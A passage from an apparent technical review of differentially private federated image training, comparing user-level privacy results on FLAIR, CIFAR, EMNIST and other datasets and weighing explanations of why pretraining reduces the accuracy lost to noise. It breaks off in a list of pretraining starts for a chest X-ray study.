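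Xu and colleagues calculated the ε of 3.90 for a hypothetical system larger than the one they simulated. The simulation had about 2,000 users per round and a noise multiplier of 0.02. They multiplied both by 64 and assumed a population of ten million, about 1,100 times as many people as in their data. The million users assumed for FLAIR were a similar extrapolation, but a smaller one.

They also report a run on 98,960 people, without any extrapolation. With a noise multiplier of 1.39, ε was 24.86 and the model recognised only 19.8 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary DP-FedAvg, which also adds noise to the last layer, recognised 13.4 per cent. The ε for replacing a person can be up to about twice the ε for adding or removing one, but the guarantee is weak even if 24.86 is halved, because a probability could still change by a factor of about 250,000.

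The results on natural photographs are also mixed:

| Data | Users | Noise multiplier | DP-FedEmb | DP-FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1,262 | 0.02 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Plant and animal species | 9,275 | 0.5 | 40.9 | 29.6 |

Both landmark models beat pooled training, but a noise multiplier of 0.02 gives no useful privacy guarantee with 1,262 users. The species run has ε = 16.06, and its scores are for a much looser threshold, which allows one false match in ten. DP-FedEmb's large lead in the species run shows the advantage of not adding noise to the last layer.

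All the experiments in the table started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. To measure the effect of pretraining, Xu and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, on DigiFace with and without it. Before training on DigiFace, the ImageNet model recognised only 0.27 per cent of the pairs. Even so, pretraining raised the score without noise from 57.1 to 65.2 per cent after 400 rounds and from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent after 800. The gain was larger in the shorter run, which helps private training because fewer rounds need less noise.

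Pretraining improved the score by more than 5 per cent at every noise level compared, and by a similar amount without noise. This experiment therefore shows that pretraining gives a better private model, but it provides little evidence on whether pretraining reduces the accuracy lost to privacy. Pretraining on landmark photos sometimes gave worse results than no pretraining.

Freezing weights worked much less well here than on FLAIR. Without noise, the score fell roughly in proportion to the number of weights frozen. With noise, a ResNet-50 with about a third of its weights frozen beat the same network with no weights frozen only when the noise was so high that both performed poorly. This may be because FLAIR's labels, such as *animal* and *food*, are close to what an ImageNet network already distinguishes, while telling faces apart requires new features.

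### When there are only a few hundred users

Tobaben and colleagues repeated their federated experiment on two datasets with far fewer users than FLAIR. They split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, among 500 artificial users with 100 pictures each. Federated EMNIST has handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 real writers. They raised ε from 2 to 8 because the noise would have been excessive at 2. Training ran for 500 rounds, and the scores are plain accuracy in per cent.

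| Network and trained part | CIFAR-100, without → with privacy | EMNIST, without → with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all | 72.8 → 15.6 | 78.4 → 65.5 |
| ResNet-18, last layer | 63.3 → 27.1 | 65.4 → 58.0 |
| ViT-B, all | 90.8 → 41.2 | 80.5 → 69.7 |
| ViT-B, last layer | 84.6 → 50.8 | 72.7 → 62.6 |

The best private model on CIFAR-100 lost 33.8 points of accuracy, even with a large pretrained network and a privacy budget four times as large as FLAIR's. The best one on EMNIST lost 10.8 points. Pretraining should have helped less on EMNIST, because handwriting looks much less like ImageNet than CIFAR-100 does. The most likely reason for the smaller loss is that EMNIST has almost seven times as many users. It also has fewer classes, 62 instead of 100.

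Results at this scale are worse without pretraining. Lange, Borchardt and Rahm (2025), in *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling*, trained a small network from scratch with 30 clients per round. Their privacy guarantee covers all of a client's data, so it is user-level if each client is one person. The private models did no better than random guessing at ε between 1 and 3, both on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 725.

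They then loosened the privacy budget to ε between 10 and 30. With the CIFAR-10 images spread evenly over the clients, accuracy at ε = 10 was 38.4 per cent, compared with 61.0 without privacy. When each client had an uneven mix of classes, it was 16.8 per cent, compared with 44.2 without privacy and 10 for random guessing. The formal protection at ε = 10 is still weak, because adding or removing one user's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. Accuracy on SVHN fell less, from 86.6 to 76.5 per cent.

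Granqvist and colleagues, in their CIFAR-10 benchmark, also trained small networks from scratch on the same images. One of the two groups assumed a million users and lost 1.6 points of accuracy at ε = 2. The other counted its 500 clients as the whole population and lost 22.6 points at ε = 10. The networks and training schedules differ, but the gap is large and the greater loss came with the looser privacy budget, which suggests that population size is the main cause.

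Lange and colleagues also tested a partial remedy that lets each client choose a privacy budget and picks clients with looser budgets more often, so the gain in accuracy comes entirely from clients who accept weaker protection. When 54 per cent of clients chose ε = 10, 37 per cent chose 20 and the rest chose 30, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.4 to 41.9 per cent with evenly spread data and from 16.8 to 25.4 per cent with uneven classes.

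With a few thousand users, a model can remain fairly accurate on an easy task under a strict privacy budget. On handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, one model reached 90.7 per cent accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 97.0 per cent without differential privacy.

*PrivacyBench* (Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe loss of accuracy that is harder to interpret. It trained a ResNet-18 to grade dementia from brain scans, with the data split among three clients representing hospitals. Federated training without differential privacy matched the 98 per cent accuracy of pooled training. Adding differential privacy with ε of 0.5 or 1 cut accuracy to 13 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random among the four classes. On skin lesions, accuracy fell from 81 to 18 per cent.

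It is unclear whether this is a failure of *user-level* privacy. Obiefuna and colleagues tested four ways of adding differential privacy. Two clip each client's whole update at the server, which protects a hospital as a unit, and another uses Opacus, a software library that normally clips the gradient of each record. Their summary table gives one private score per dataset without identifying the method used. Training time rose from 11 minutes to almost four hours, which suggests clipping of single records, because clipping and adding noise to whole updates takes little computation (it added 9 per cent to the running time of the FLAIR simulation). Slower convergence could also explain the increase.

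A guarantee that hides one hospital out of three would be nearly unworkable. Random sampling gives no extra protection because all three take part in every round. Under the central-limit calculation, ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ need a noise multiplier of about 12. For a network with 11.7 million weights, the norm of the noise in the average would be more than 13,000 times the clipping norm. Hospitals that want to protect patients need a guarantee for each patient, which spreads the noise over thousands of people instead of three institutions.

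### The highest scores so far

At FLAIR's real population and ε = 2, the highest published per-class AP appears to be the 59.0 that Tobaben and colleagues reached in 2023 by training the last layer of ViT-B. Their 89.2 with FiLM is the highest overall AP. Assuming a million users, Granqvist and colleagues reached a per-class AP of 61.6 with noise that partly cancels between rounds. This record is only 2.6 points higher than Tobaben and colleagues' and was set with about a sixteenth of the noise but a much weaker network.

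Nobody seems to have published a run of a private ViT-B with noise for a million users. Such a run could plausibly score well above 62, since the non-private ViT-B reached 74.7.

*FedHarmony* (2026) uses FLAIR to study how to combine models from users whose labels occur together in different patterns, without differential privacy. Its baseline, ordinary federated averaging, reaches a per-class AP of 35.4 and an overall AP of 70.6. Song and colleagues got 50.1 and 82.8 without privacy, even starting from random weights, so the training set-ups must differ a good deal, and the *FedHarmony* scores can't serve as a baseline for the private ones.

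## Why a pretrained start lowers the cost

Pretraining also improves models trained without privacy, so explaining the smaller accuracy loss means explaining why pretraining helps so much more when training adds noise. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with published scores for GPT-2, a language model, on a task that involves writing descriptions of table entries. Without privacy, pretraining raised the score from 65.7 to 69.5 out of 100. At ε = 8, it raised the score from 24.3 to 63.2. Privacy therefore lowered the score by about 41 points when training started from random weights and by about 6 points when it started from pretrained ones.

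Researchers have proposed five overlapping explanations. Several can be true at once, but they lead to different conclusions about which weights to train and when noise does the most damage.

### The size of the effect for images

De, Berrada and colleagues at DeepMind measured the effect in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), using central training with record-level privacy. In their main experiment, they used ImageNet as the private dataset and pretrained on JFT-300M, an internal collection of 300 million labelled images. They first removed copies of ImageNet pictures from JFT-300M. When CIFAR-10 was the private dataset, they pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

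| Private data and budget | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 8 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 81.4 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 56.8 | 94.8 |

Both ImageNet runs used a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, but the run from random weights trained every weight, while the pretrained run trained only the last layer. A ResNet-50 trained without privacy reaches an accuracy in the high seventies, so from random weights the noise removed more than half of the accuracy. The best ImageNet model, a larger network pretrained on four billion images, reached 86.7 per cent at ε = 8, against 88.5 when fine-tuned without privacy. On CIFAR-10, pretraining added 15 points at ε = 8 and 38 points under the tighter budget of ε = 1.

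Accuracy from random weights also depends on the training method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, De and colleagues raised a network's validation accuracy from 50.8 to 79.7 per cent without any public data. The largest gains came from group normalisation and averaging each image's gradient over 16 altered copies before clipping. Some of the advantage of pretraining in other experiments may therefore reflect poorly trained baselines. FLAIR's random start used group normalisation, but Song and colleagues tried few settings.

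### Less to learn through the noise

The simplest explanation is that a pretrained model starts near a good solution, so it has less to learn from noisy updates. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, likewise argues that a strong start needs fewer private training steps, which use less of the privacy budget.

In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved an upper bound, for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, on how far above the minimum the private model's loss can end up. The bound is proportional to D, the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, so starting half as far away halves the bound.

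Measurements on real networks also show a shorter distance from a pretrained start. In *Where to Begin?*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran federated training without privacy and found that an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 began closer to its final weights on CIFAR-10 than a randomly initialised one. Ganesh and colleagues measured how far two private speech recognisers ended from a reference model trained without privacy. The distance was 671 with public pretraining and 1,738 without it.

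A pretrained model can start close to its final weights and still have a higher initial error than a randomly initialized one. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a ResNet-18 for handwritten characters had an initial loss of 6.58 with ImageNet weights and 4.17 with random ones, but the pretrained model still learned faster. Its advantage apparently comes from how easily training can improve the starting weights, which the initial loss does not measure.

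The prediction that pretraining shortens training also has limited support. Song and colleagues trained for 5,000 rounds on FLAIR both with and without pretraining, so fewer rounds cannot explain the difference there. De and colleagues took 4,000 steps, or about 800 passes through the data, to fine-tune one pretrained network on ImageNet at ε = 8, far more than non-private fine-tuning normally takes. Pretraining makes shorter training possible, but private fine-tuning does not always benefit from training for less time.

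### Features that need little change

An image network's early and middle layers turn pixels into features, such as textures and shapes, and its last layer turns the features into class scores. If pretraining has already produced useful features, only the last layer has to learn from the private data how to combine them. Training a small part of the network should then give nearly the accuracy of training all of it, and noise should reduce accuracy less when only that part is trained.

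De and colleagues tested the prediction on Places-365, a set of 1.8 million scene photographs, with a network pretrained on JFT-300M. When they trained only the last layer, accuracy was 54.5 per cent without privacy and 54.4 per cent at ε = 8. When they trained all layers, it was 57.0 per cent without privacy and 55.1 per cent at ε = 8. Privacy barely reduced accuracy in last-layer training, but full training still gave the more accurate private model.

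Their results on CIFAR-100, with ImageNet pretraining, show how the answer changes with the budget:

| Trained part | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| All layers | 67.4 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |

Adapting the network's features improves accuracy from ε = 2 upwards, but at ε = 1 the extra noise outweighs the gain.

Good features help even when they are designed by hand. De and colleagues compare their from-scratch models with a classifier that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained on fixed, hand-designed image features. On CIFAR-10 that classifier reached 60.3 per cent at ε = 1, against 56.8 for the best deep network trained from random weights. At ε = 3 the deep network was ahead, by 70.7 to 69.3, because a classifier on the hand-designed features reaches only about 71 per cent even without privacy. This is fairly direct evidence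 for the explanation, since the hand-designed features provide neither a pretrained network nor a starting point near a solution.

The same approach works for language. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reports that privately fine-tuning less than 1 per cent of the parameters of RoBERTa-Large, a text model, gives accuracy comparable to full non-private fine-tuning.

This explanation fails when the pretrained features don't suit the task. Nguyen and colleagues found that, without any noise, training only the last layer was much worse than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, though nearly as good for predicting words on Stack Overflow. Freezing weights also gave worse results in the face-recognition experiments. For their two-layer network, Xu and Chen proved that the error of private fine-tuning rises as the pretraining features and the private features diverge, and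 can exceed the error of training from scratch.

Several researchers therefore look for a compromise. *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* (2022) proposes training the first and last layers, and treats the choice of layers as a setting to tune. *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024) analyses training the last layer first and then the whole network, and derives a curve for dividing the privacy budget between the two stages.

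### Gradients with few important directions

Training every weight can work well even when the noise vector is many times longer than the signal. Li and colleagues explain this by the directions of the gradients. A small step changes the loss by roughly the dot product of the gradient and the step, so noise at right angles to the gradient has almost no immediate effect. If all the gradients in a training run lie in a few directions, most of the noise is at right angles to them.

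To make this precise, they define a number G_k for every k. It is the greatest length the gradient can have after removing its part in the best k directions. G_0 is the greatest length of the whole gradient. If G_k shrinks fast enough, at most G_0/k^c for some c above ½, then the excess loss is at most about

G_0 · D · ( √(k · log(1/δ)) / (εn) + 1/k^c )

for any choice of k, where n is the number of training examples. The first term is the damage from noise in the k important directions, and the second comes from the part of the gradient outside them. The total number of weights does not appear. In the usual worst-case bound, the first term contains √d instead of √k. For a network with 11.2 million weights √d is about 3,350, while for k = 100 the square root is 10.

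They then tested the idea on DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuning it at ε = 8 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained about seven million weights and got roughly 90 per cent accuracy, against 92 without privacy. They collected the average gradient from each of 2,000 updates, before adding noise, and found the directions that accounted for most of the gradients' length. Then they trained again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top k of these directions but still adding noise to all seven million weights. With k = 100, the model was as accurate as in the first run.

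So about 100 directions contained enough signal for the task. However, Li and colleagues took the directions from gradients without noise, so the second run was a diagnostic test and not a private method. The proof covers only convex losses, and its algorithm also pulls the weights gently back towards their starting point, which stops noise from building up in the unimportant directions. The measured gradients were also less concentrated than the theorem requires. The strength of the kth direction fell roughly as k^(−0.6). If that curve holds throughout, the top 100 directions contain about 80 per cent of the gradients' squared length, while the theorem requires more than 99 per cent. Li and colleagues describe the validation as incomplete.

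Gradients are also concentrated in networks without pretraining. Zhang (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, trained small image classifiers from random weights and found that 10 per cent of the weights accounted for 86.4 per cent of the gradients' squared length. Concentration could therefore explain the benefit of pretraining only if pretraining increased it, and neither Zhang nor Li and colleagues compared pretrained and random starts on the same network.

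Nguyen and colleagues did compare them on a related property, the curvature of the loss surface. Noise that has no first-order effect still raises the loss where the surface curves upwards, and it does more harm where the curve is steep. They measured the steepest curvature at the start of training, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives:

| Task | Random start | Pretrained start |
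|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,843 | 662 |
| Handwritten characters | 356 | 26 |
| Stack Overflow | 185 | 151 |
| Reddit | 1,310 | 647 |

Pretraining lowered the curvature on all four tasks, and by a factor of 7 to 14 on the two image tasks. The same amount of noise should then do less damage. These figures cover only the steepest direction at the first step, while the damage depends on the curvature in all directions, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

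Newer work on language models suggests that noise outside the important directions can harm training. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) reports that privacy noise blurs the concentrated structure of the gradients, and that private training is faster after a filtering step partly restores it. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short private run to find the main directions of change, then adds noise only in those directions.

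### Does the number of trained weights matter?

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, yet large networks often do better than small ones in private training. In *SPARTA*, Makni, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet, after fine-tuning them with record-level privacy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2. For the "chosen fifth" column, they trained the last layer, the bias terms and the normalisation weights, plus the 20 per cent of the other weights that seemed most useful.

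| Network | Without privacy | All weights | Chosen fifth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT Tiny (about 6 million weights) | 84.9 | 61.2 | 69.6 | 58.1 |
| DeiT Small (about 22 million) | 88.2 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 64.6 |
| DeiT Base (about 86 million) | 90.5 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 66.4 |

With all weights trained, the largest network lost 12 points of accuracy to privacy and the smallest lost 24, although the largest received noise on about 15 times as many weights. But within each network, training a fifth of the weights beat training all of them, by 8.4 points for DeiT Tiny and 1.7 for DeiT Base. At ε = 8, these gains shrank to 4.6 and 0.3 points. Training only the last layer, which puts noise on the fewest weights, gave the worst accuracy in every case.

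A larger pretrained network is usually also a better one, which explains the comparison between rows. De and colleagues found that networks that scored higher on their pretraining task always did better after private fine-tuning. Size helps less without pretraining. On CIFAR-10 from random weights, their 16-layer network was slightly more accurate than the 40-layer one at ε = 1 (56.8 against 56.4 per cent) but less accurate at ε = 8 (79.5 against 81.4 per cent).

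The comparison within a row depends on whether a weight carries more signal than noise. Zhang states the condition for a single step. Suppose training updates k of the d weights, v is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and G_frozen is the part of the average gradient that belongs to the frozen weights. Freezing them gives a more accurate update if

‖G_frozen‖² < (d − k) · v².

The left side is the signal lost and the right side is the noise avoided. Both can be estimated for FLAIR, using the noise level from the worked example. With 17,000 of 11.2 million weights trained, the right side is about 134C², where C is the clipping norm. The left side can't exceed C², because the average of clipped updates is never longer than C, so on this test training all the weights would never make sense.

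But a single-step comparison ignores that signal accumulates over rounds faster than noise does. If the signal points the same way in every round, the left side must be multiplied by the number of rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, freezing then helps only if the steady signal in the frozen weights is shorter than about 0.16C. With a million users, the noise is 16 times smaller and the threshold falls to about 0.01C. This estimate is rough because real gradients change direction during training, but it fits the federated results. Tobaben and colleagues gained accuracy by freezing most of ResNet-18 at FLAIR's real population, while Granqvist and colleagues assumed a million users and lost almost no accuracy when training every weight.

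The square-root rule is therefore correct about the noise, but the number of weights alone is a poor guide to accuracy. The number of weights matters most when the population is small or ε is low, because many weights then carry less signal than noise. When there is little noise, freezing weights mainly removes useful signal. A sensible approach is to choose the best available pretrained network, whatever its size, and decide separately how much of it to train.

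Which weights are trained seems to matter less than how many. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, without pretraining, Zhang got 55.2 per cent accuracy by training all the weights throughout, 63.2 per cent by freezing a random set after a short warm-up, and 64.4 per cent by selecting the weights by their noisy gradients during the warm-up. In a similar test on a pretrained ResNet-18, Makni and colleagues got 77.8 per cent with a random choice and 77.9 per cent with one based on noisy gradients. Their own method, which sums the gradient sizes over whole rows of weights so that some of the noise cancels, reached 78.8 per cent. An ideal choice that ignored privacy would have reached 79.3 per cent.

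### Finding the right region of the loss surface

The loss surface of a neural network has many valleys, or basins, some much deeper than others. Ganesh and colleagues propose that training has two phases, first getting the model into a good basin and then finding the lowest point there. Near a random start, the gradient towards the best basin can be weak, so noise can easily push the model into a worse one. Public pretraining would complete the first phase without any noise.

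They prove that such tasks exist by building one. The model has two groups of weights, θ₁ with p⁴ weights and θ₂ with only p, and its loss is

ℓ₁(θ₁) + p · q(θ₁) · ℓ₂(θ₂).

The loss ℓ₁ is low when θ₁ is close to a hidden target, and ℓ₂ is low when θ₂ is close to another. The factor q is 1 when θ₁ is in the right basin and 0 when it is far away, so changing θ₂ has no effect on the loss until θ₁ enters the basin.

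Finding a target from examples amounts to estimating an average. Without privacy, the error with n examples is about 1/n, whatever the number of weights. With privacy at ε = 1, it is about (number of weights)/n² + 1/n. Suppose there are p public examples and p² private ones, for instance 100 and 10,000. The errors are then:

| Data | Getting into the basin (θ₁) | Finding the lowest point in it (θ₂, error multiplied by p) |
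|---|---|---|
| p public examples | 1/p | about 1 |
| p² private examples | about 1 | about 1/p |

Training on either dataset alone fails at one of the two tasks. Pretraining on the public examples and then fine-tuning privately succeeds at both, with a total error of about 1/p. The model stays in the basin during fine-tuning because the second target lies within a much smaller range than the first.

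A second theorem covers public data that differ from the private data. If the public examples contain nothing about the second target, which the theorem allows, no amount of them is enough without private data. Private training alone would succeed with far more private data (p⁵ examples). Ganesh and colleagues therefore interpret the result to mean that a little public data can greatly reduce the amount of private data needed.

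Their experiments test whether noise does more damage early in training. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 58,000 private images and 2,000 public ones, making 200 passes over the public images before or after the private training. Accuracy was highest when all the passes came before the private training, though passes beyond about 100 added little. The same happened with 20,000 images from CINIC-10, a similar but different dataset. This second test favours pretraining, however, because finishing on different images makes the model fit the private ones less well.

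In a cleaner test that used no public data, Ganesh and colleagues lowered the noise in either the first or the last pass of private training while keeping the total privacy budget the same.

| ε | Less noise in the first pass | Less noise in the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 49.6 | 48.0 |
| 8 | 54.0 | 52.0 |

Lower noise early on improved accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts, but by at most two points, and at ε = 1 the gain was about the size of the variation between runs. One pass out of many can show only part of the effect, but the gain is still much smaller than the 15 to 38 points that De and colleagues found from pretraining on the same images.

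For the speech recogniser, they mapped the loss at mixtures of three models' weights. The reference model and the pretrained private model lay in the same basin, and a ridge separated them from the private model trained from scratch. But ridges are common even without noise. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. The map did not include a non-private model trained from scratch on the same 90 per cent of the data, which would have shown whether noise caused the ridge. It also used only 128 speech samples.

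### Users' updates that agree

The four explanations so far apply to any private training. The fifth concerns federated learning, where users have different photos, so their updates may pull the model in different directions.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this disagreement by dividing the sum of the updates' squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. The result is 1/m if all m updates in a round are identical and 1 if they are at right angles to each other. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 split unevenly among users, the updates were almost at right angles when training started from random weights. When it started from ImageNet weights, the updates agreed much more, and the direction of the average update was steadier from round to round early in training.

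Even without noise, pretraining narrowed the accuracy gap between evenly and unevenly split data on all four tasks. It also let devices train for more passes before reporting without harming the final model. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) found the same kind of agreement by comparing what ten clients' models computed for the same images. After pretraining, the models were more alike in their lower, middle and upper layers. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that averaging the clients' models damaged the features less when training began from ImageNet weights.

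These benefits do not necessarily reduce the accuracy lost to privacy, because they also raise accuracy without privacy. Agreement among users' updates reduces this loss only if it strengthens the signal relative to the noise, and geometry suggests that it can. Suppose 5,000 users send updates of length C. If the updates are at right angles, their average has a length of C/√5000, or about 0.014C. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.01 (1 means the same direction), the average has a length of about 0.10C. The noise is the same in both cases, so this slight agreement makes the signal about seven times as strong.

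Nguyen and colleagues added no noise, so their experiments do not test this calculation. Agreement between users also can't be the whole explanation, since De and colleagues saw very large gains in centralised training, where there are no users to disagree. (Gradients from single images may agree more after pretraining too, but they did not measure this.)

Pretraining doesn't remove the disagreement either. *TCT* (2022) reports that an ImageNet start greatly improved federated averaging on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but uneven data still lowered its accuracy. In *FedLWS* (2025), a pretrained ResNet-20 reached 91.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a mild imbalance between clients and 86.7 per cent with a severe one. On CIFAR-100 it reached 66.8 and 64.0 per cent.

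Agreement among users' updates would also help common classes more than rare ones. Most FLAIR users have photos of *structure*, so after pretraining their updates can reinforce each other. The few users with photos of *religion* could barely move the average even if their updates agreed perfectly. This fits the FLAIR results, where pretraining helped common classes much more than the rarest ones.

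## How the gain depends on the pretraining data

Pretraining helps most when the features it learns suit the private task. FLAIR is a favourable case because its photos, like ImageNet's, come from a public website and show everyday things. Several groups have varied the public images, the private images or both to see how the gain changes. They trained on pooled data with record-level privacy, so their scores don't predict a federated system's accuracy, but they show how much the choice of pretraining data matters.

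### Transfer difficulty

Tobaben and colleagues measured how poorly a network's pretrained features suit a new task. They fine-tuned the network twice without privacy, once training all the weights and once training only the last layer, and calculated

TD = 100 · (Acc_all − Acc_last) / Acc_all,

where Acc is the accuracy of each version. If the features already suit the task, training the rest of the network adds little, and the transfer difficulty TD is close to zero. They call scores up to 5 low, 5 to 10 medium and anything higher high.

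For a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the score was 1.0 for CIFAR-10, 7.8 for CIFAR-100 and 52.9 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Visual similarity to ImageNet alone is a poor guide to the score. Satellite images scored 1.7 and microscope images of lymph-node tissue 3.8, though neither looks much like ImageNet. The highest scores came from tasks that involve locating objects, judging their orientation or counting them, which training a network to name objects does little to teach.

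Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the network and the training settings. A low score can also mean that neither version learned much. Retinal scans scored 0.2, and a ResNet-50 graded them almost as well at ε = 1 (73 per cent) as without privacy (75 per cent), probably because most of the scans have the same grade.

The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B with 100 training images per class. Each value is the highest accuracy from training all the weights, only the FiLM and last layers, or only the last layer.

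| Private data | TD | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | Without privacy | Points lost at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 90.6 | 93.9 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 20.0 |
| SVHN | 52.9 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 53.4 | 91.2 | 74.2 |

The gap widens with difficulty. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are the fairest to compare, because both have ten classes and so had 1,000 training images each. CIFAR-100 had 10,000. When it had only 1,000 images, or ten per class, accuracy at ε = 1 was 5.7 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent without privacy. Too few images per class can therefore reduce accuracy as much as unsuitable features can.

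Freezing most of the network helped on FLAIR, but it helps less when the pretrained features don't suit the new task. With 500 SVHN images per class and no privacy, training only the last layer gave 52.6 per cent accuracy, while training all the weights gave 94.2 per cent.

### How many more pictures privacy requires

Tobaben and colleagues also calculated how much extra data makes up for the noise. They found the smallest number of pictures per class that private training needed to match the accuracy of non-private training with five or ten pictures per class. On average, private training needed about 4 to 8 times as many pictures at ε = 8. At ε = 1, it needed about 20 times as many when training only the last layer and about 35 times as many when training all the weights.

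On CIFAR-100, ViT-B with FiLM was 84.2 per cent accurate without privacy when trained on ten images per class. At ε = 1, it reached 71.6 per cent with 100 images per class and 84.9 per cent with 250. By linear interpolation, it would need about 242 images per class, or 24 times as many, to match the non-private accuracy. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives 57 images per class, or about six times as many.

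The multipliers were about the same for easy and hard datasets. This seems to contradict the table above, but it happens because the private model has a lower accuracy to match on hard datasets. With ten SVHN pictures per class, the best non-private ViT-B was only 31 per cent accurate, and a private model can match that without learning the task well. Matching a more accurate SVHN model is much harder. Non-private training reached 91.2 per cent with 100 pictures per class, while private training at ε = 8 reached only 84.4 per cent with 500.

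These multipliers are for the number of images. Under user-level privacy, the noise depends on the number of users, so a service would need more users rather than more images from the same users.

### From landscapes to animals

In *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022) chose public and private images with different subjects. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on Places365, which contains photographs of scenes such as landscapes and buildings, and then fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet, where many classes are animals.

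The best model reached 47.9 per cent accuracy at ε = 10. *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* (Kurakin and Geambasu, 2022), a Google blog post about the same work, gives 47.5 per cent, against about 70 per cent for a similar model without privacy. The paper's abstract gives 75 per cent as the non-private figure, but that matches the larger ResNet-50 in the paper's results. The ResNet-18 reached 70.8 per cent without privacy, so privacy lowered accuracy by about 23 points.

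Pretraining on the scenes still helped a lot. Under matched settings at ε = 10, training from random weights gave 20.6 per cent accuracy, and fine-tuning all the weights of the pretrained network gave 37.7. Freezing three of the network's four layer groups raised this to 40.7, but freezing all four lowered it to 36.9, so the scene features needed some adapting. Larger batches account for the rest of the rise to 47.9.

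De and colleagues later reached up to 81.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 after pretraining on JFT-300M, which is larger and more like ImageNet. The pretraining data can't explain the whole difference, because they also used a larger network and better training methods. Even without pretraining, they reached 32.4 per cent with a tighter privacy budget.

### Larger pretraining sets

In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022) pretrained the same large vision transformer on two versions of JFT, with 300 million and four billion images. Both models trained for a similar number of steps, so the second saw more varied images but did not train for longer. They then trained each model's last layer on ImageNet at ε = 10. The larger set raised private accuracy from 80.0 to 81.0 per cent and the best non-private accuracy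 from 86.2 to 86.9, so the gap narrowed only from 6.2 to 5.9 points.

Most of that gap came from the batch size rather than from noise. The private runs used about a million images per step, and batches that large also hurt non-private training. When the non-private runs used the same batch size, the gap was 1.4 points with the smaller pretraining set and 1.5 with the larger. More pretraining images improved the model but did not make it less sensitive to noise. Moving up one network size had more effect, narrowing the gap to the best non-private score from 7.5 to 6.2 points.

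Extra pretraining data can matter much more when the initial pretraining set is smaller. In *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022) trained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, using a method that needs few noisy steps.

| Pretraining data | Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 53.7 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
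| ImageNet-21K | ViT-B | 78.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| JFT, three billion images | ViT-G | 79.0 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 90.1 |

In the first two rows, which use the same network size, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K pretraining cut the accuracy loss from 6.5 to 1.6 points at ε = 1 and from 17.7 to 5.8 points at ε = 0.1. ImageNet-21K has many more classes, so it probably covers more of what is needed to classify CIFAR-100 images.

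The third row uses a different network as well as different data, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Its advantage almost disappears at ε = 0.1, and at ε = 0.01 the same method scored 72.1 with JFT and 77.1 with ImageNet-21K. ViT-G produces more features per image, so its last layer has more weights that receive noise, which may explain its lower score.

### Chest X-rays from five starts

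Medical images are a sterner test, because they are private in practice and look nothing like web photographs. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained and tested classifiers on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries. Every classifier in the main comparison was a ConvNeXt-Small, an image network with 49.5 million weights. It predicted four conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and a fifth label for X-rays with no finding. The group compared five starts:

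- Random weights.
- ImageNet, with labels.
- DINOv3, a model pretrained without labels on about 1.7 billion web images.
- 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a separate hospital collection.
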